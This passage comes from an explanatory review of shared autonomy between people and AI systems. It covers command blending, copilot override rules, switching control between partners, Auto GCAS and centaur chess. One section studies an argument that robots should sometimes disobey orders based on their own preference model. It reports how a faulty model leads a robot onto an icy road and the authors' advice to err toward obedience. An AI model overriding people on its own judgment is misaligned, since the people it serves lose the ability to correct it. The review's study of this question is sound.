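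In simulation, fixed blending was no better than no help. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to one task in which the person had to keep steering in the opposite direction to the model. Dragan and Srinivasa had worked out that if the machine pushes k times as hard as the person in exactly the opposite direction, the commands cancel and the arm stops when α = 1/(k + 1), which is 0.5 for equal forces. They also proved that unless the machine opposes every possible input in exactly this way, the person can always get the arm moving again by steering differently, though not necessarily to where they want it to go.

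Weighting by agreement solves the problem of opposite commands but doesn't prevent the collision with the box. The person steers forward and to the left, at right angles to the machine's command to go forward and to the right, so the cosine is zero, α is 0.5 and the hand hits the box. If both had turned half as sharply, their commands would have agreed enough to give the machine 97% of the control. The hand would then have passed safely on the right, although the person was steering left. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their blending methods could hit obstacles in such cases. They note that a person can back out by steering directly against the model, which brings α close to zero.

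These benefits also depend on the operator. On ten simulated tasks, an expert succeeded 98.8% of the time without the model's help and 92.6% to 97.4% of the time with it, but the help cut the average time for a successful attempt from 46 seconds to between 11 and 13.

### Moving a command towards what experts do

If there are good paths on both sides of the box and none through the middle, the AI could pull a clumsy leftward command towards a good leftward path instead of averaging it with a rightward one. *To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) does this with a diffusion model, the kind of network many image generators use.

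They train the network on expert demonstrations by adding random noise to the experts' actions and having the network learn to remove it. The demonstrations cover many goals, but the network never learns which goal an expert had. To repair a person's command, the system first adds noise to it:

noisy command = √s · command + √(1 − s) · noise

The number s, between 0 and 1, is smaller when the system adds more noise. The network then uses the current situation to remove the noise step by step, with each step moving the command closer to something an expert might have done there. The result stays close to what the person asked for, mistakes included, if the system adds only a little noise, but with a lot of noise it becomes expert behaviour that may serve a different goal from the person's.

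With moderate noise, a clumsy command to go left around the box is still closer to the experts' left-hand paths than to their right-hand ones, so the network should turn it into a good left-hand path. With full noise, the path goes left or right at random. In one experiment, a simulated user always aimed for the left of two targets. Moderate noise helped the user reach it more often, but at nearly full noise the runs split evenly between left and right.

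The researchers then tested the method on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a small spacecraft on a pad. A simulated pilot who sometimes pressed controls at random succeeded 21% of the time without help and 68% with it. An expert pilot's score hardly changed. But in a task where a robot arm pushes a block, the expert's success rate fell from 99% to 95%, so repair can slightly worsen the performance of a partner who doesn't need it.

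Seventeen people also played, and with assistance their success rate rose from under 2% to 32% in Lunar Lander and from 17% to 35% in a variant where the goal was to reach a point in the air. But with the same kind of assistance, a simulated pilot who did nothing succeeded 27% of the time in Lunar Lander and 20% in the variant. Most of the improvement in Lunar Lander may therefore have come from the assistant landing the craft with little useful input. The variant is better evidence that the method can improve a person's command while keeping its purpose.

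Combining beliefs about the action, instead of the commands themselves, is another way to avoid the middle. Song, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Assistron*, treat the joystick as an imperfect measurement of what the person wants and apply Bayes' rule:

P(action | command) ∝ P(command | action) · P(action)

P(action) comes from the robot model, again π0.5. Suppose the model gives an 80% probability to passing the box on the right and 20% to passing it on the left. The joystick reads 10 cm per second to the left, with a typical error of 10 cm per second. That reading is about seven times as likely if the person wants to go left than if they want to go right, so the probability of the left-hand path rises to 65%. The arm should then follow one of the two paths, not a path between them.

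Song and colleagues use an approximation of this rule because the exact calculation would be too slow for a moving arm. The approximation produced significantly shorter paths than a weighted sum when people moved a grape into a drawer. They also found that Yoneda and colleagues' method gave jerky movements with π0.5. That model generates 32 numbers at each step, but the arm uses only eight, and a joystick command doesn't specify the other 24.

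On a longer task with five parts, 17 beginners completed 91.3% of the parts with this system and 96.3% with the joystick alone. The model alone completed 13.7%. The assistance didn't improve the results, but with it people had to give input only 56.5% of the time.

Both methods depend on the model having been trained on the kind of action the person wants. If no expert in the demonstrations went left, the system treats a leftward command as an error to remove. Song and colleagues suggest detecting such cases and giving the person full control.

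### More help as the goal becomes clearer

A fixed amount of help is too much when the machine's prediction of the person's goal is uncertain and too little when the prediction is certain. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) trains a system called BRACE to adjust its help at every moment by choosing α. BRACE bases this choice on the probabilities of all the possible goals and the positions of obstacles.

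They prove that, under certain assumptions, the best α rises as the goal becomes clearer and as obstacles leave less room for error. The main assumption is that extra help is worth more for the person's true goal than on average across all the goals. This is reasonable if the machine knows how to reach each goal, since helping effectively towards the wrong goal hinders the person.

In a test with 12 people moving a cursor between obstacles, α started at about 0.28 and rose to about 0.74 during a movement. On a separate set of recorded movements, the system identified the right goal 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path and 98.7% after three quarters. People succeeded 98.3% of the time with BRACE, 86.8% when they set α themselves, and 72.1% unaided. They took 3.3 seconds with BRACE and 8.4 seconds unaided. BRACE raised the success rate by 26 percentage points over unaided control,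 and the paper's headline figure of 36.3% is the relative improvement.

The researchers found that a goal predictor could estimate probabilities accurately and still lead to help at the wrong times. A small uncertainty matters more in a narrow passage than in open space, but training only for accuracy doesn't reflect that difference. So they trained the predictor further on the results of the help it led to. The success rate rose from 81.5% with a fixed predictor to 94.9%. The robot arm tests used simulated people, so the only evidence from real users comes from the cursor tests.

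Even when the goal is certain, the person and the machine may choose different sides of the box on the way to the cup beyond it. In that example, raising α from 0.28 to 0.74 would take it through the whole range in which the hand hits the box. BRACE takes obstacles into account, but it still combines the two commands by a weighted sum.

BRACE also needs a list of the possible goals in advance, which is harder to provide in a kitchen than on a screen. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose goals, such as "open the oven", from a description of the scene. Several copies of the model propose goals in parallel, and the system merges those that mean the same thing. It stops collecting proposals when it estimates at least a 95% chance that a new one would repeat an earlier one. The list changes as the person works, so opening the oven makes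 "put food in the oven" a likely next goal.

The technique is called a particle filter, and each proposed goal is one particle. Joystick movements raise the probability of the goals they fit. The robot starts helping only when one goal's probability exceeds 80%, and even then α is 0.1. In the box example, an α that small would let the hand pass on the person's side. If the person's movements fit none of the goals, the robot stops helping, and the language model uses the mismatch when it next proposes goals.

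Twelve people tried this new system, plain joystick control, and two other kinds of assistance, including SAPS. With the new system, they succeeded about as often and finished about as quickly as with the joystick alone, but they spent less time steering. Eleven of the 12 liked it best. Eight ranked SAPS last, and users complained that it "often resisted their inputs", although they had told it their goal out loud. The new system had to infer the goal, but it left the person nine tenths of the control while doing so.

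### Undoing the damage on the next turn

In chess, an engine can repair its partner's move only on its own next turn, and if it does, it can't use that turn for anything else. The robot experiments don't measure this kind of repair separately, so the figures below are illustrative.

Suppose the human moves a knight to a useless square. The engine could move it back, but their side would then have spent two moves achieving nothing while the opponent made two useful ones. If undoing the move gives the pair an expected score of 0.50, and continuing the attack with the knight out of play gives 0.60, the engine should continue. A strong language model that takes over a weaker one's failing work has the same choice between undoing that work and continuing from it.

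Repair is more worthwhile when the damage would recur. In a shared kitchen, a pot in the wrong place might add two seconds to every trip past it. If moving the pot takes six seconds, doing so saves time when more than three trips remain.

The choice also depends on who acts next. Suppose the human's mistake has made a position complicated. Playing on is worth 0.70 if the engine makes the next move and 0.40 if the human does. A quiet repairing move gives up the attack but is worth 0.60 if the engine moves next and 0.58 if the human does. An ordinary engine plays on because it evaluates positions using only its own skill. If a fair coin decides who moves next, playing on is worth 0.55 and the repair 0.59. The repair is better whenever the human has more than about a 36% chance of moving next. A repair can therefore be worth a turn because it makes the situation manageable for the partner, even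 when a strong player could have coped without it.

Some errors cannot be undone. In the wildfire game, a burnt tile stays burnt, and a player who puts out the wrong fire loses a step while the other fires spread. An AI taking the next turn could only contain the new fires. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with the real arm, knocking an object over ended the attempt at once.

Whether to check an action beforehand depends on how bad its failure would be. If a partner drops one object in ten and picking it up takes 20 seconds, the pair lose an average of two seconds per object, so a three-second check isn't worth it. If the object is a glass that takes five minutes to replace, the average loss is 30 seconds and the check is well worth it. Song and colleagues' system applies this idea to the machine's errors by prompting the person to guide the arm when it is about to grasp or release something.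 In one run, the model lost sight of a cup and was about to drop a pen outside it, and the user moved the pen over the cup in time.

Even a reversible error can spoil later work if nobody corrects it. Zhou and colleagues also ran chains of five tasks in which each task began from the state the previous one had left. The model alone completed the whole chain in 19 of 30 attempts. With agreement-weighted corrections from an expert, it completed the chain in 23, and the expert gave input on only 13.7% of the steps. The gap in success rates was 6.7 percentage points on the first task and 13.3 on the fifth, which is consistent with early corrections also helping later tasks, but 30 chains are too few to be sure.

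The hardest case is an action that looks like a mistake but belongs to a plan the AI hasn't seen. Javdani and colleagues looked at individual movements and found that users who preferred ordinary blending had often steered against the robot's help. They took this as a sign that the robot was following a different strategy from the user's. The robot's measure of a good movement depended only on the distance to the object and how far the robot departed from the user's command, so someone taking a longer route to avoid knocking over a glass would have seemed to be making an error.

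Suppose the AI is 70% sure that a strange move was a mistake. If it was, undoing it raises the expected score from 0.50 to 0.60. If it was part of a good plan, undoing it lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.55. The average effect is 0.7 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.25 = −0.005, so the AI should leave the move alone. It would have to be more than 71% sure to justify undoing the move, because interfering with a good plan lowers the score by more than fixing a mistake raises it.

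The person's next action can show whether the move was planned or a slip. Suppose the AI undoes the move anyway, and the person makes it again. Someone with a plan might do that 90% of the time, and someone who had slipped only 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a plan rises from 30% to 79%, and undoing the move a second time would be a clear error. Without this update, the two could spend the rest of the task reversing each other's work. This is worse under alternating control, where each reversal uses up a whole turn, than under blended control, where the person can keep giving input.

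For this calculation, the AI must allow for a plan it can't identify, as Fu and colleagues' system does when it stops helping because no goal on its list fits.

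## Overriding a partner and deciding when control passes

An AI that can't tell what goal its partner is pursuing may still find an action that is better than the partner's for every goal the partner might have. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024), the AI copilot replaces the human pilot's action only if its own action meets this condition.

### Better under every goal

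At each time step, the copilot compares the two actions goal by goal and works out a score:

A = (1/G) · Σ sign[ Q(s, copilot's action | goal) − Q(s, pilot's action | goal) ]

The sum runs over all G possible goals. Each goal adds 1 if the copilot's action is better and subtracts 1 if it is worse. The copilot overrides the pilot only if A equals 1.

Suppose the pilot of a small spacecraft could be heading for any of three landing pads. The copilot would steer left, which is better for two of the pads and worse for the third. The score is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3, so the copilot leaves the pilot's action unchanged. A moment later, the craft starts to tip over. Levelling it is better for all three pads, so the score is 3/3 = 1 and the copilot levels it.

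The score doesn't reflect how much better or worse an action is. If steering left were worth 0.30 more for two of the pads and 0.02 less for the third, it would gain about 0.19 on average, but the third pad would still block it. An action that is only slightly better for all three pads triggers an override. The rule is therefore very cautious about the pilot's goal, but it doesn't stop the copilot from interfering for tiny gains. McMahan and colleagues suggest that a later version could give less weight to unlikely goals, which would also keep them from blocking useful overrides.

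They tested the rule with the diffusion copilot of Yoneda and colleagues, which pulls a person's command towards what an expert might do. This copilot normally adjusts every command, but under the all-goals rule the adjusted command replaces the pilot's only if it passes the test. The game was Lunar Lander, with the landing pad in one of nine places, and only the pilot could see which one. The table gives the share of successful landings.

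| | Simulated expert | Simulated noisy pilot | Simulated laggy pilot | Eight people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 100% | 21% | 61% | 14.0% |
| Copilot always active | 93.3% | 75% | 92% | 68.2% |
| Copilot under the all-goals rule | 100% | 83% | 100% | 91.7% |

The noisy pilot sometimes acted at random, and the laggy one sometimes repeated its previous action. The always-active copilot made the expert perform slightly worse, as Yoneda and colleagues had found in their block-pushing task, but the all-goals rule did not.

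The eight people made 270 attempts each, without knowing which kind of help they had. They crashed in 3.6% of attempts with the always-active copilot and 8.2% under the all-goals rule. But with the copilot they ran out of time or landed in the wrong place in another 28.2%, which almost never happened under the rule. On these figures, the always-active copilot is better only if a crash is more than about six times as bad as a missed landing.

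People rated each kind of control from 1 to 5 for how easy the task was, how much in control they felt, and how much they believed their inputs affected the craft's path. The all-goals rule scored higher than the always-active copilot on all three. On the last question, which McMahan and colleagues used to measure autonomy, it scored about as high as flying alone. This is surprising, because the copilot must have changed the path a great deal to raise the success rate from 14% to 92%. People may not notice an override that lasts a fraction of a second, so the ratings are good evidence that they felt in control, but not of how much control they had.

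### What the guarantee leaves out

McMahan and colleagues prove that the pair does at least as well as the pilot alone when the pilot is nearly perfect, and at least as well as the copilot when the pilot's actions are nearly the worst possible. Most people fall in between, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

The guarantee also needs a list of goals that includes the real one. If the list contains only landing pads and a player wants to hover and look at the landscape, the copilot could satisfy its rule and still override the player. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to reach targets, the researchers replaced the true list with randomly sampled nearby positions. A noisy pilot still improved from 1.6 to 2.9 targets per minute, compared with 3.3 when the copilot had the real list. An expert dropped slightly, from 18.8 to 18.0.

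Q also relies on a less obvious assumption. McMahan and colleagues took their action values from an expert program, so each value assumes that an expert will take every later action. This is the solo value again, and it leads to a bad override in the chess example from the first section. Winning is the only goal there, so the all-goals condition doesn't prevent the override. If the engine continues, the quiet move B is worth 0.75 and the sharp move A is worth 0.90, so the rule lets the engine replace the human's choice of B with A. But if the human then has to make the next move, A is worth only 0.41, compared with 0.735 for B.

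The problem is less serious in Lunar Lander than in chess because the copilot checks again at the next time step and can often override the next mistake too. Using the team value would solve the problem in chess, but it requires a model of the partner. McMahan and colleagues deliberately avoided partner models so that the same copilot could help an expert and a beginner without retraining.

### The argument against always obeying

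A bolder machine would work out what the person wants and override any action that falls short of it. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, examined when this is better than doing as one is told. They assume that a person gives a robot orders and the robot can either follow them or do something else. Their argument has four premises:

- The person and the robot want the same outcome.
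- The person knows how much each outcome is worth, and the robot doesn't.
- The robot can learn about this from the person's orders.
- The person sometimes gives an order that isn't the best one.

A robot that always obeys carries out the person's mistaken orders along with the good ones, so a robot can do better only by sometimes disobeying. This is possible because even an error-prone person gives good orders more often than bad ones, so the robot can learn more about the person's preferences from a series of orders than from the latest one alone. Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot has a correct model and chooses the best action for its average estimate of those preferences, it never does worse in expectation than an obedient robot. The two do equally well only if the person makes no mistakes.

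Suppose a person tells a delivery robot each morning to take the north or south road. The person prefers the north road but gives the wrong order one day in five. The robot is given this error rate but not the preference, and it starts with even odds that the person prefers north. Each order for north multiplies those odds by four, and each order for south divides them by four. After nine orders for north and one for south, the odds are 65,536 to 1. A robot that always obeys takes the preferred road on 80% of days, while one that learns from the orders soon takes it almost every day.

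Suppose the tenth order, the one for the south road, was intentional because the north road was icy that morning. The robot's model doesn't include ice, so the robot calculates odds of 65,536 to 1 that the order was a slip and drives onto the icy north road. Those odds are unreliable because they come from the same faulty model.

Milli and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with ten possible actions. When the robot's model left out some of the features that mattered to the person, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient one. When the model included extra features that didn't matter, the robot still did better than an obedient one, and it disobeyed less often than with the correct model. If designers are unsure what people care about, it is therefore safer to include extra features than to risk leaving out ones that matter.

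A robot can misjudge how often a person errs and still take the same actions as it would with a correct estimate, if it uses the preferences that make the person's orders so far most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate). This holds for one particular model of human error, in which people are less likely to choose worse options, and real people don't follow it exactly.

The same kind of robot can sometimes detect that its model lacks something. Some set of preferences can explain almost any single order, so after one order the robot should nearly always agree with it. If it often disagrees, its model is probably incomplete and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, a robot that obeyed its first ten orders while running this check did better than one without the check when features were missing from the model, and just as well when none were missing. But the check would not have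 detected that the model lacked the ice, because a simple preference for the south road would explain a single order to take it.

### The case for leaving the human the final word

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience. The icy road example suggests why. A gap in the robot's model produces the same error every time it is icy, whereas a person's slip spoils only one delivery. A person with the final word can stop the robot when it repeats an error, but otherwise the robot can dismiss their objection as another mistaken order.

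The argument for disobedience also leaves out much of what makes taking turns difficult. Milli and colleagues prove their theorems for a simplified game in which one action has no effect on the next situation. Nobody has to continue from what the robot did, and the person doesn't become annoyed or start giving orders differently after the robot ignores one. Including these effects would often make disobedience less beneficial than it is in the theorems.

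Giving the human the final say has drawbacks, which are greatest when the human can't use it sensibly. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should give way to an owner who takes the wheel because it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident. An unconscious driver can't take the wheel at all. A system that always gives the human the final say therefore still needs a way to determine who is fit to use it.

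### The price of changing hands

Overriding a single action can take only an instant, but taking over for longer is more demanding because the new controller has to work out what is going on. The switching program of Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues therefore adds two penalties to the cost of what happens in the task, one for whoever is in control and one for each switch.

Suppose the penalty on a difficult stretch of road is 1.0 per step when the machine drives and 0.8 when the human drives, and each switch adds a penalty of 1. Handing over to the human and back again adds 2 and saves 0.2 per step, so it lowers the total penalty only if the difficult stretch lasts more than ten steps. On a shorter stretch, the machine should keep control even though the human drives better there.

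The program usually has to learn how good each driver is. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues therefore split each step into two layers. In the first, the program picks who acts, and that driver's habits determine the action. In the second, the action changes the situation on the road. The program can then learn about the driver and the road separately, so what it learns about the road still applies when the person driving changes.

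Before each drive, the program picks the most favourable description of the drivers and the road that still fits its data, and plans as if it were true. It will give control to a driver it has little data on, because that driver might be excellent. If the driver turns out to be poor, the new data rule out the favourable description. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues prove that the program's total shortfall against the best possible switching rule grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero.

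In one simulation, the machine had learned to drive on empty roads, while the simulated human misjudged obstacles at random but coped better with traffic. The program that assigned control learned to leave quiet roads to the machine and hand over to the human when traffic became heavy. It did about as well as a standard learning algorithm with one pair of drivers, and much better with ten different humans, when it could pool what it learned about the road.

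The experiment with one pair ran for 20,000 drives of ten steps each, which is no problem in a simulator. The optimism would be hard to defend on a real road, because it means putting a person in charge in heavy traffic partly to find out how well they cope.

### When the human can demand control

Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues let a manager program assign control. Banik and Hovakimyan's 2025 model instead leaves the decision to the partners and lets the human demand control from the AI. Banik and Hovakimyan developed this model further in two 2026 papers, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* and *Flip-Team*.

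Suppose the AI is in control. Let D be the expected cost from now on if the AI keeps control, minus the expected cost if the human has it. Taking over costs the human h, for example in attention, and asking for relief costs the AI a. If the human demands control and the AI hasn't asked for relief, the demand succeeds with probability p. Compared with having the human already in control, the three options cost:

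AI keeps control: D

Human demands control: h + (1 − p) · D

Both agree to hand over: h + a

Demanding control is better than leaving the AI in charge when D exceeds h/p, and better than an agreed handover when D is below a/(1 − p). One of the 2026 papers uses h = 0.3 and a = 0.2. If p is 0.7, the two thresholds are 0.43 and 0.67:

| D | AI keeps control | Human demands control | Agreed handover | Cheapest |
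|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.50 | AI keeps control |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Human demands control |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.50 | Agreed handover |

For passing control from the human to the AI, the threshold is still the partners' combined switching costs, h + a, which is 0.5 here. So the AI keeps control until the human would be better by 0.43, and the human keeps it until the AI would be better by 0.5. Between those two points, whoever already has control should keep it. An observer who compared only the partners' skill would often see the less skilled one in control and think that something had gone wrong.

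A demand that often fails isn't worth making. The two thresholds leave room for a useful demand only if

p ≥ h / (h + a) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

If p is 0.5, the human should never demand control unilaterally, and the partners should agree to a handover once D exceeds 0.5. The rule as published leaves the AI in control until D reaches h/p, here 0.6, because the proof doesn't compare leaving the AI in control with an agreed handover. If a demand always succeeds, the human should take over as soon as D exceeds 0.3. Demands always succeeded with Zhou and colleagues' robot arm, because touching the joystick gave the person full control. The human should therefore step in earlier when the takeover button is more reliable.

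In *Flip-Team*, p is the chance that an attempt to take over succeeds. The other 2026 paper treats p as the person's inclination to intervene. It proposes estimating p from how often the person has overridden the AI when they could have, and alerting people whose p is low. But a person may rarely intervene because they are inattentive or because they are satisfied that the AI is doing well. The count would be low in both cases, so the system might keep alerting people who have no reason to act.

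Banik and Hovakimyan tested their rule on a simulated drone descending to a target height. The simulated human corrected errors faster than the AI, but at a higher cost.

| Who has control | Total cost | Average number of switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI throughout | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human throughout | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Human whenever the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
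| Banik and Hovakimyan's rule | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

The rule's cost is 6% lower than the human's alone and 11% lower than the AI's alone. The paper's conclusion reports much larger reductions, which its table doesn't support. The most natural rule, calling in the human whenever the error is large, is worse than never switching. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary switches, but the natural rule switches only half as often as theirs. Timing seems a better explanation, because in their model the cost of a switch rises with the drone's distance from its target, and the natural rule calls in the human when that distance is large.

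The lane-keeping simulation in *Flip-Team* gives less support to human override. The method lowered worst-case cost by about 19% compared with the AI alone, but by only about 1% compared with the human alone. Demands succeeded with probability 0.6, but the chosen costs made them useful only above 0.67. Overriding therefore played no part, and the small gain came from agreed handovers.

No people took part in either simulation. Both papers assume that the partners want exactly the same thing, though the 2025 version includes an extension for partners whose aims differ somewhat. That extension is closer to the case where a person disagrees with the AI about the goal.

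### Taking over as errors pile up

In these models, a single number such as D tells the partners how badly things are going. Someone supervising a coding agent has to judge this from the agent's recent mistakes. Yan and colleagues therefore let the expected rate of new incidents depend on the old ones:

rate of incidents now = baseline rate + Σ (remaining effect of each past incident)

Each incident raises the rate of further incidents, and this effect fades with time. It is also weaker when the human checks the work. A cluster of recent errors can therefore justify taking over even if the work still looks fine, and a quiet period can justify handing control back.

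Yan and colleagues trained a switching policy in a simulated project, and it scored better than leaving either the AI or the human in charge throughout. When the AI started in control, the human had control 46.4% of the time. Halving how strongly errors caused more errors reduced the human's share to 0.9%, and raising it by half increased the share to 73.6%. The right amount of supervision therefore depends heavily on whether an agent's errors tend to spread, which its average error rate doesn't measure.

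The cost of the human's time mattered about as much. When it was 25% below the baseline, the human had control for 76.0% of the time if the AI started and 99.6% if the human started. When it was 25% above, the shares were 13.7% and 19.1%. A higher fee for each switch gave the human less time in control if the AI started and more if the human started. Banik and Hovakimyan's thresholds also tend to leave control with whoever already has it.

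The simulation assumes that human checking works and that the supervisor notices incidents promptly. If the supervisor notices errors late, they can accumulate before anyone takes over, which would favour steadier supervision.

The policy also can't trigger an immediate takeover. It sets the rate of switching, but the exact moment is random. At a rate of one switch every two minutes on average, the probability of a switch within the next ten seconds is about 8%. That is acceptable for deciding who should work on a project this afternoon, but not when an agent is about to delete a database. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need an instant override, which their model does not include.

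### Pulling up before the ground

Fighter aircraft already carry the kind of emergency override Inagaki describes, which acts when the pilot doesn't. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been in service on F-16s since 2014. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When it detects an imminent crash, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

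Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how the system saved a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The aircraft fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet while the instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student to recover. With less than four seconds left, the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive. Neither a warning nor the right to make the final decision would have helped this pilot.

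The official counts of such rescues differ slightly, probably because they date from different times. After a rescue in July 2020, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives 12 and 13. These figures cover only F-16s. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s.

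No one seems to have published a count of nuisance activations, where the system took control from a pilot who didn't need help, so nobody outside the Air Force can say what share of its overrides were justified. According to Shapiro, the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. This shows that the manoeuvre works, but not whether it starts only when necessary.

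Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the designers' three requirements for the system in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions ranks last even though it is the system's purpose. The researchers interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms.

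To find out when an automatic pull-up would be a nuisance, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain and recover at the last moment they found comfortable. A later pull-up wouldn't bother them, because they would already have acted. The system has to act between that moment and the last instant at which the aircraft can still clear the ground, a period the developers call the nuisance budget.

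A pilot who is still diving after a longer wait is also much more likely to need help. Suppose the pilot is incapacitated in one dive out of 10,000. If the system acted at a point where 5% of alert pilots would still be diving, only about one override in 500 would be necessary. If it waited until only one alert pilot in a million would still be diving, 99% of its overrides would be necessary. But a very late pull-up sometimes fails. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crashes that had happened in the past.

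The all-goals rule also fits ground collisions almost perfectly. Hitting the ground is bad whether the pilot is practising a bombing run or chasing another aircraft, so the system can act without identifying the pilot's goal. Because it acts late, the pilot can pursue either goal until almost the last moment. It also avoids the problem of the replaced chess move. The system completes the recovery itself and returns control when the aircraft is flying safely away from the ground, so the pilot doesn't have to finish a difficult manoeuvre that a computer began.

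Pilots can switch the system off, and Lockheed Martin says they can also override it. They therefore keep final control while they are able to act. This addresses much of Milli and colleagues' concern about wrong models, since an alert pilot who knows something missing from the terrain map can refuse the help. When the pilot is unconscious and can't refuse, there is no better plan for the system to disrupt.

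Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move towards each other as an automatic pull-up approaches. The test pilots said that this helped them anticipate what the system would do. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots could also use the arrowheads to judge how low they can safely fly, although the design assumes that they fly as they did before. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), which followed pilots using the system in service, found that the display could change how they fly. If it does, the number of rescues overstates the benefit, because some of those pilots might not have flown so low without the system.

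## What centaur chess and pair Go records show

Since 1998, people have teamed up with computer programs to play board games in public, often for prize money. People commonly cite the results to argue that a human and a machine together can beat either one alone, but the results come from two very different formats. In centaur chess, the human consults a program as much as they like and chooses every move. In pair Go, the human and the program take turns placing stones and may not consult each other.

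Of the two, only pair Go involves alternating control, because a centaur chess player can reject the program's suggestions. Centaur results are therefore evidence about whether human judgement adds anything to a strong program, but not about whether a person can continue from moves the program chose.

### Centaur chess from 1998 to 2017

After losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in May 1997, Garry Kasparov proposed advanced chess, in which both players have a computer's help. He and Veselin Topalov played the first match in León, Spain, in June 1998, with an hour each per game and the program Fritz 5 to analyse positions. It ended 3–3. Kasparov said that an advanced game is over once someone has a winning position, presumably because a player with an engine doesn't lose the advantage. Viswanathan Anand won the León events of 1999, 2000 and 2001, then lost to Vladimir Kramnik in 2002.

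The León players were elite grandmasters with equally fast computers, so these matches compared people with each other, not centaurs with computers playing alone. Freestyle chess allowed the second comparison because anyone could enter from home as a human, a program or a centaur, with any software and hardware. Eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, with €132,000 in prizes, provide most of the evidence for centaurs.

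Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs playing as ZackS, won the first PAL/CSS Freestyle chess tournament, though many people had expected the grandmasters to win. They ran three computers at once, and Kasparov credited their success to their skill in getting the programs to look deeply into the right positions.

A centaur player typically formed a plan, had the program check it for blunders, and compared the lines that survived. The program often rated two or more moves as equal, and the player then used their own judgement to choose between them. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) report in *Modeling the Centaur* that centaur players credited much of their success to knowing their programs' strengths and weaknesses. The differences between human and computer play were once easy to describe. In tests that Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko published in 1982, computers excelled at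 calculation problems, while people were better at positional problems, particularly those involving pawns.

Knowing a program's weaknesses is a different skill from playing well. Shoresh and Loewenstein cite a study by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch that compared the same people's results in ordinary and freestyle tournaments and found no relationship between the two.

Shoresh and Loewenstein also write that centaurs consistently took first place in the freestyle tournaments, although programs were already superhuman. Most of the winners fit this claim. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, won two tournaments, and Jiří Dufek, Dagh Nielsen, Anson Williams and Eros Riccio won one each. But Zorchamp, the entry of the chess computer Hydra from the United Arab Emirates, won the second tournament, and it is unclear how much a human contributed.

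These tournaments can't show how much any of the humans contributed. The entrants chose their own computers, programs and opening preparation, so a centaur may have won because of better equipment. A fair test would have the same program play on the same computer with and without a human partner. If 64% of games end in draws, the test would need about 900 games to distinguish an advantage of two points in a hundred from luck.

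The number of centaur winners is also weak evidence that the humans contributed. If four in five serious entries were centaurs and the humans added nothing, centaurs would still win at least seven of eight tournaments about half the time.

As engines improved, the case for centaurs weakened. In 2013, the economist Tyler Cowen and others could hardly see any major advantage for centaurs over computers alone. In 2017, Kasparov still expected that a centaur with the right operator could beat the best computers. At the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament held that year, an engine named Zor came first and the best centaur came third. This was only one tournament, and it lacked controls, as the earlier ones had.

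### Correspondence chess today

Correspondence chess, in which a game can last for years, is now the best place to look for a human contribution. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, so a serious player is a centaur with plenty of time to think. ChessBase's *Correspondence Chess* (2015) put the share of draws at 80–90% and described the game as in crisis. The share of draws has since risen to practically 100% at the top.

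The 33rd world championship final ran from November 2022 to August 2025. According to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025), 126 of its 136 games were draws. The other ten counted as wins only because one of the 17 players, the former world champion A. S. Dronov, died during the event. The ten players who got these wins drew all their other games and shared the title. The remaining six must have drawn with Dronov, presumably before he died, so who became world champion seems to have depended on who had not yet finished their game with him.

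The 34th final began in December 2024 with only 15 players, because the ICCF couldn't find 17 qualified people who wanted to play. By August 2026, 54% of the games (about 57 of 105) had finished, all of them in draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

About 183 games in these two finals ended without anyone winning by better play. If they are typical, probably fewer than one game in sixty is won that way. The share could be higher, because the unfinished games of the 34th final may include the most difficult ones.

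The humans may still contribute to the play, because the draws show only that no difference between the finalists, whether in chess skill, computing power or hours of work, was large enough to win a game. Chess is probably a draw with good play on both sides. Once both players have an engine that can hold a slightly worse position, further improvement by either no longer affects the score. A person who slightly improved every tenth move would get the same result as one who copied the engine.

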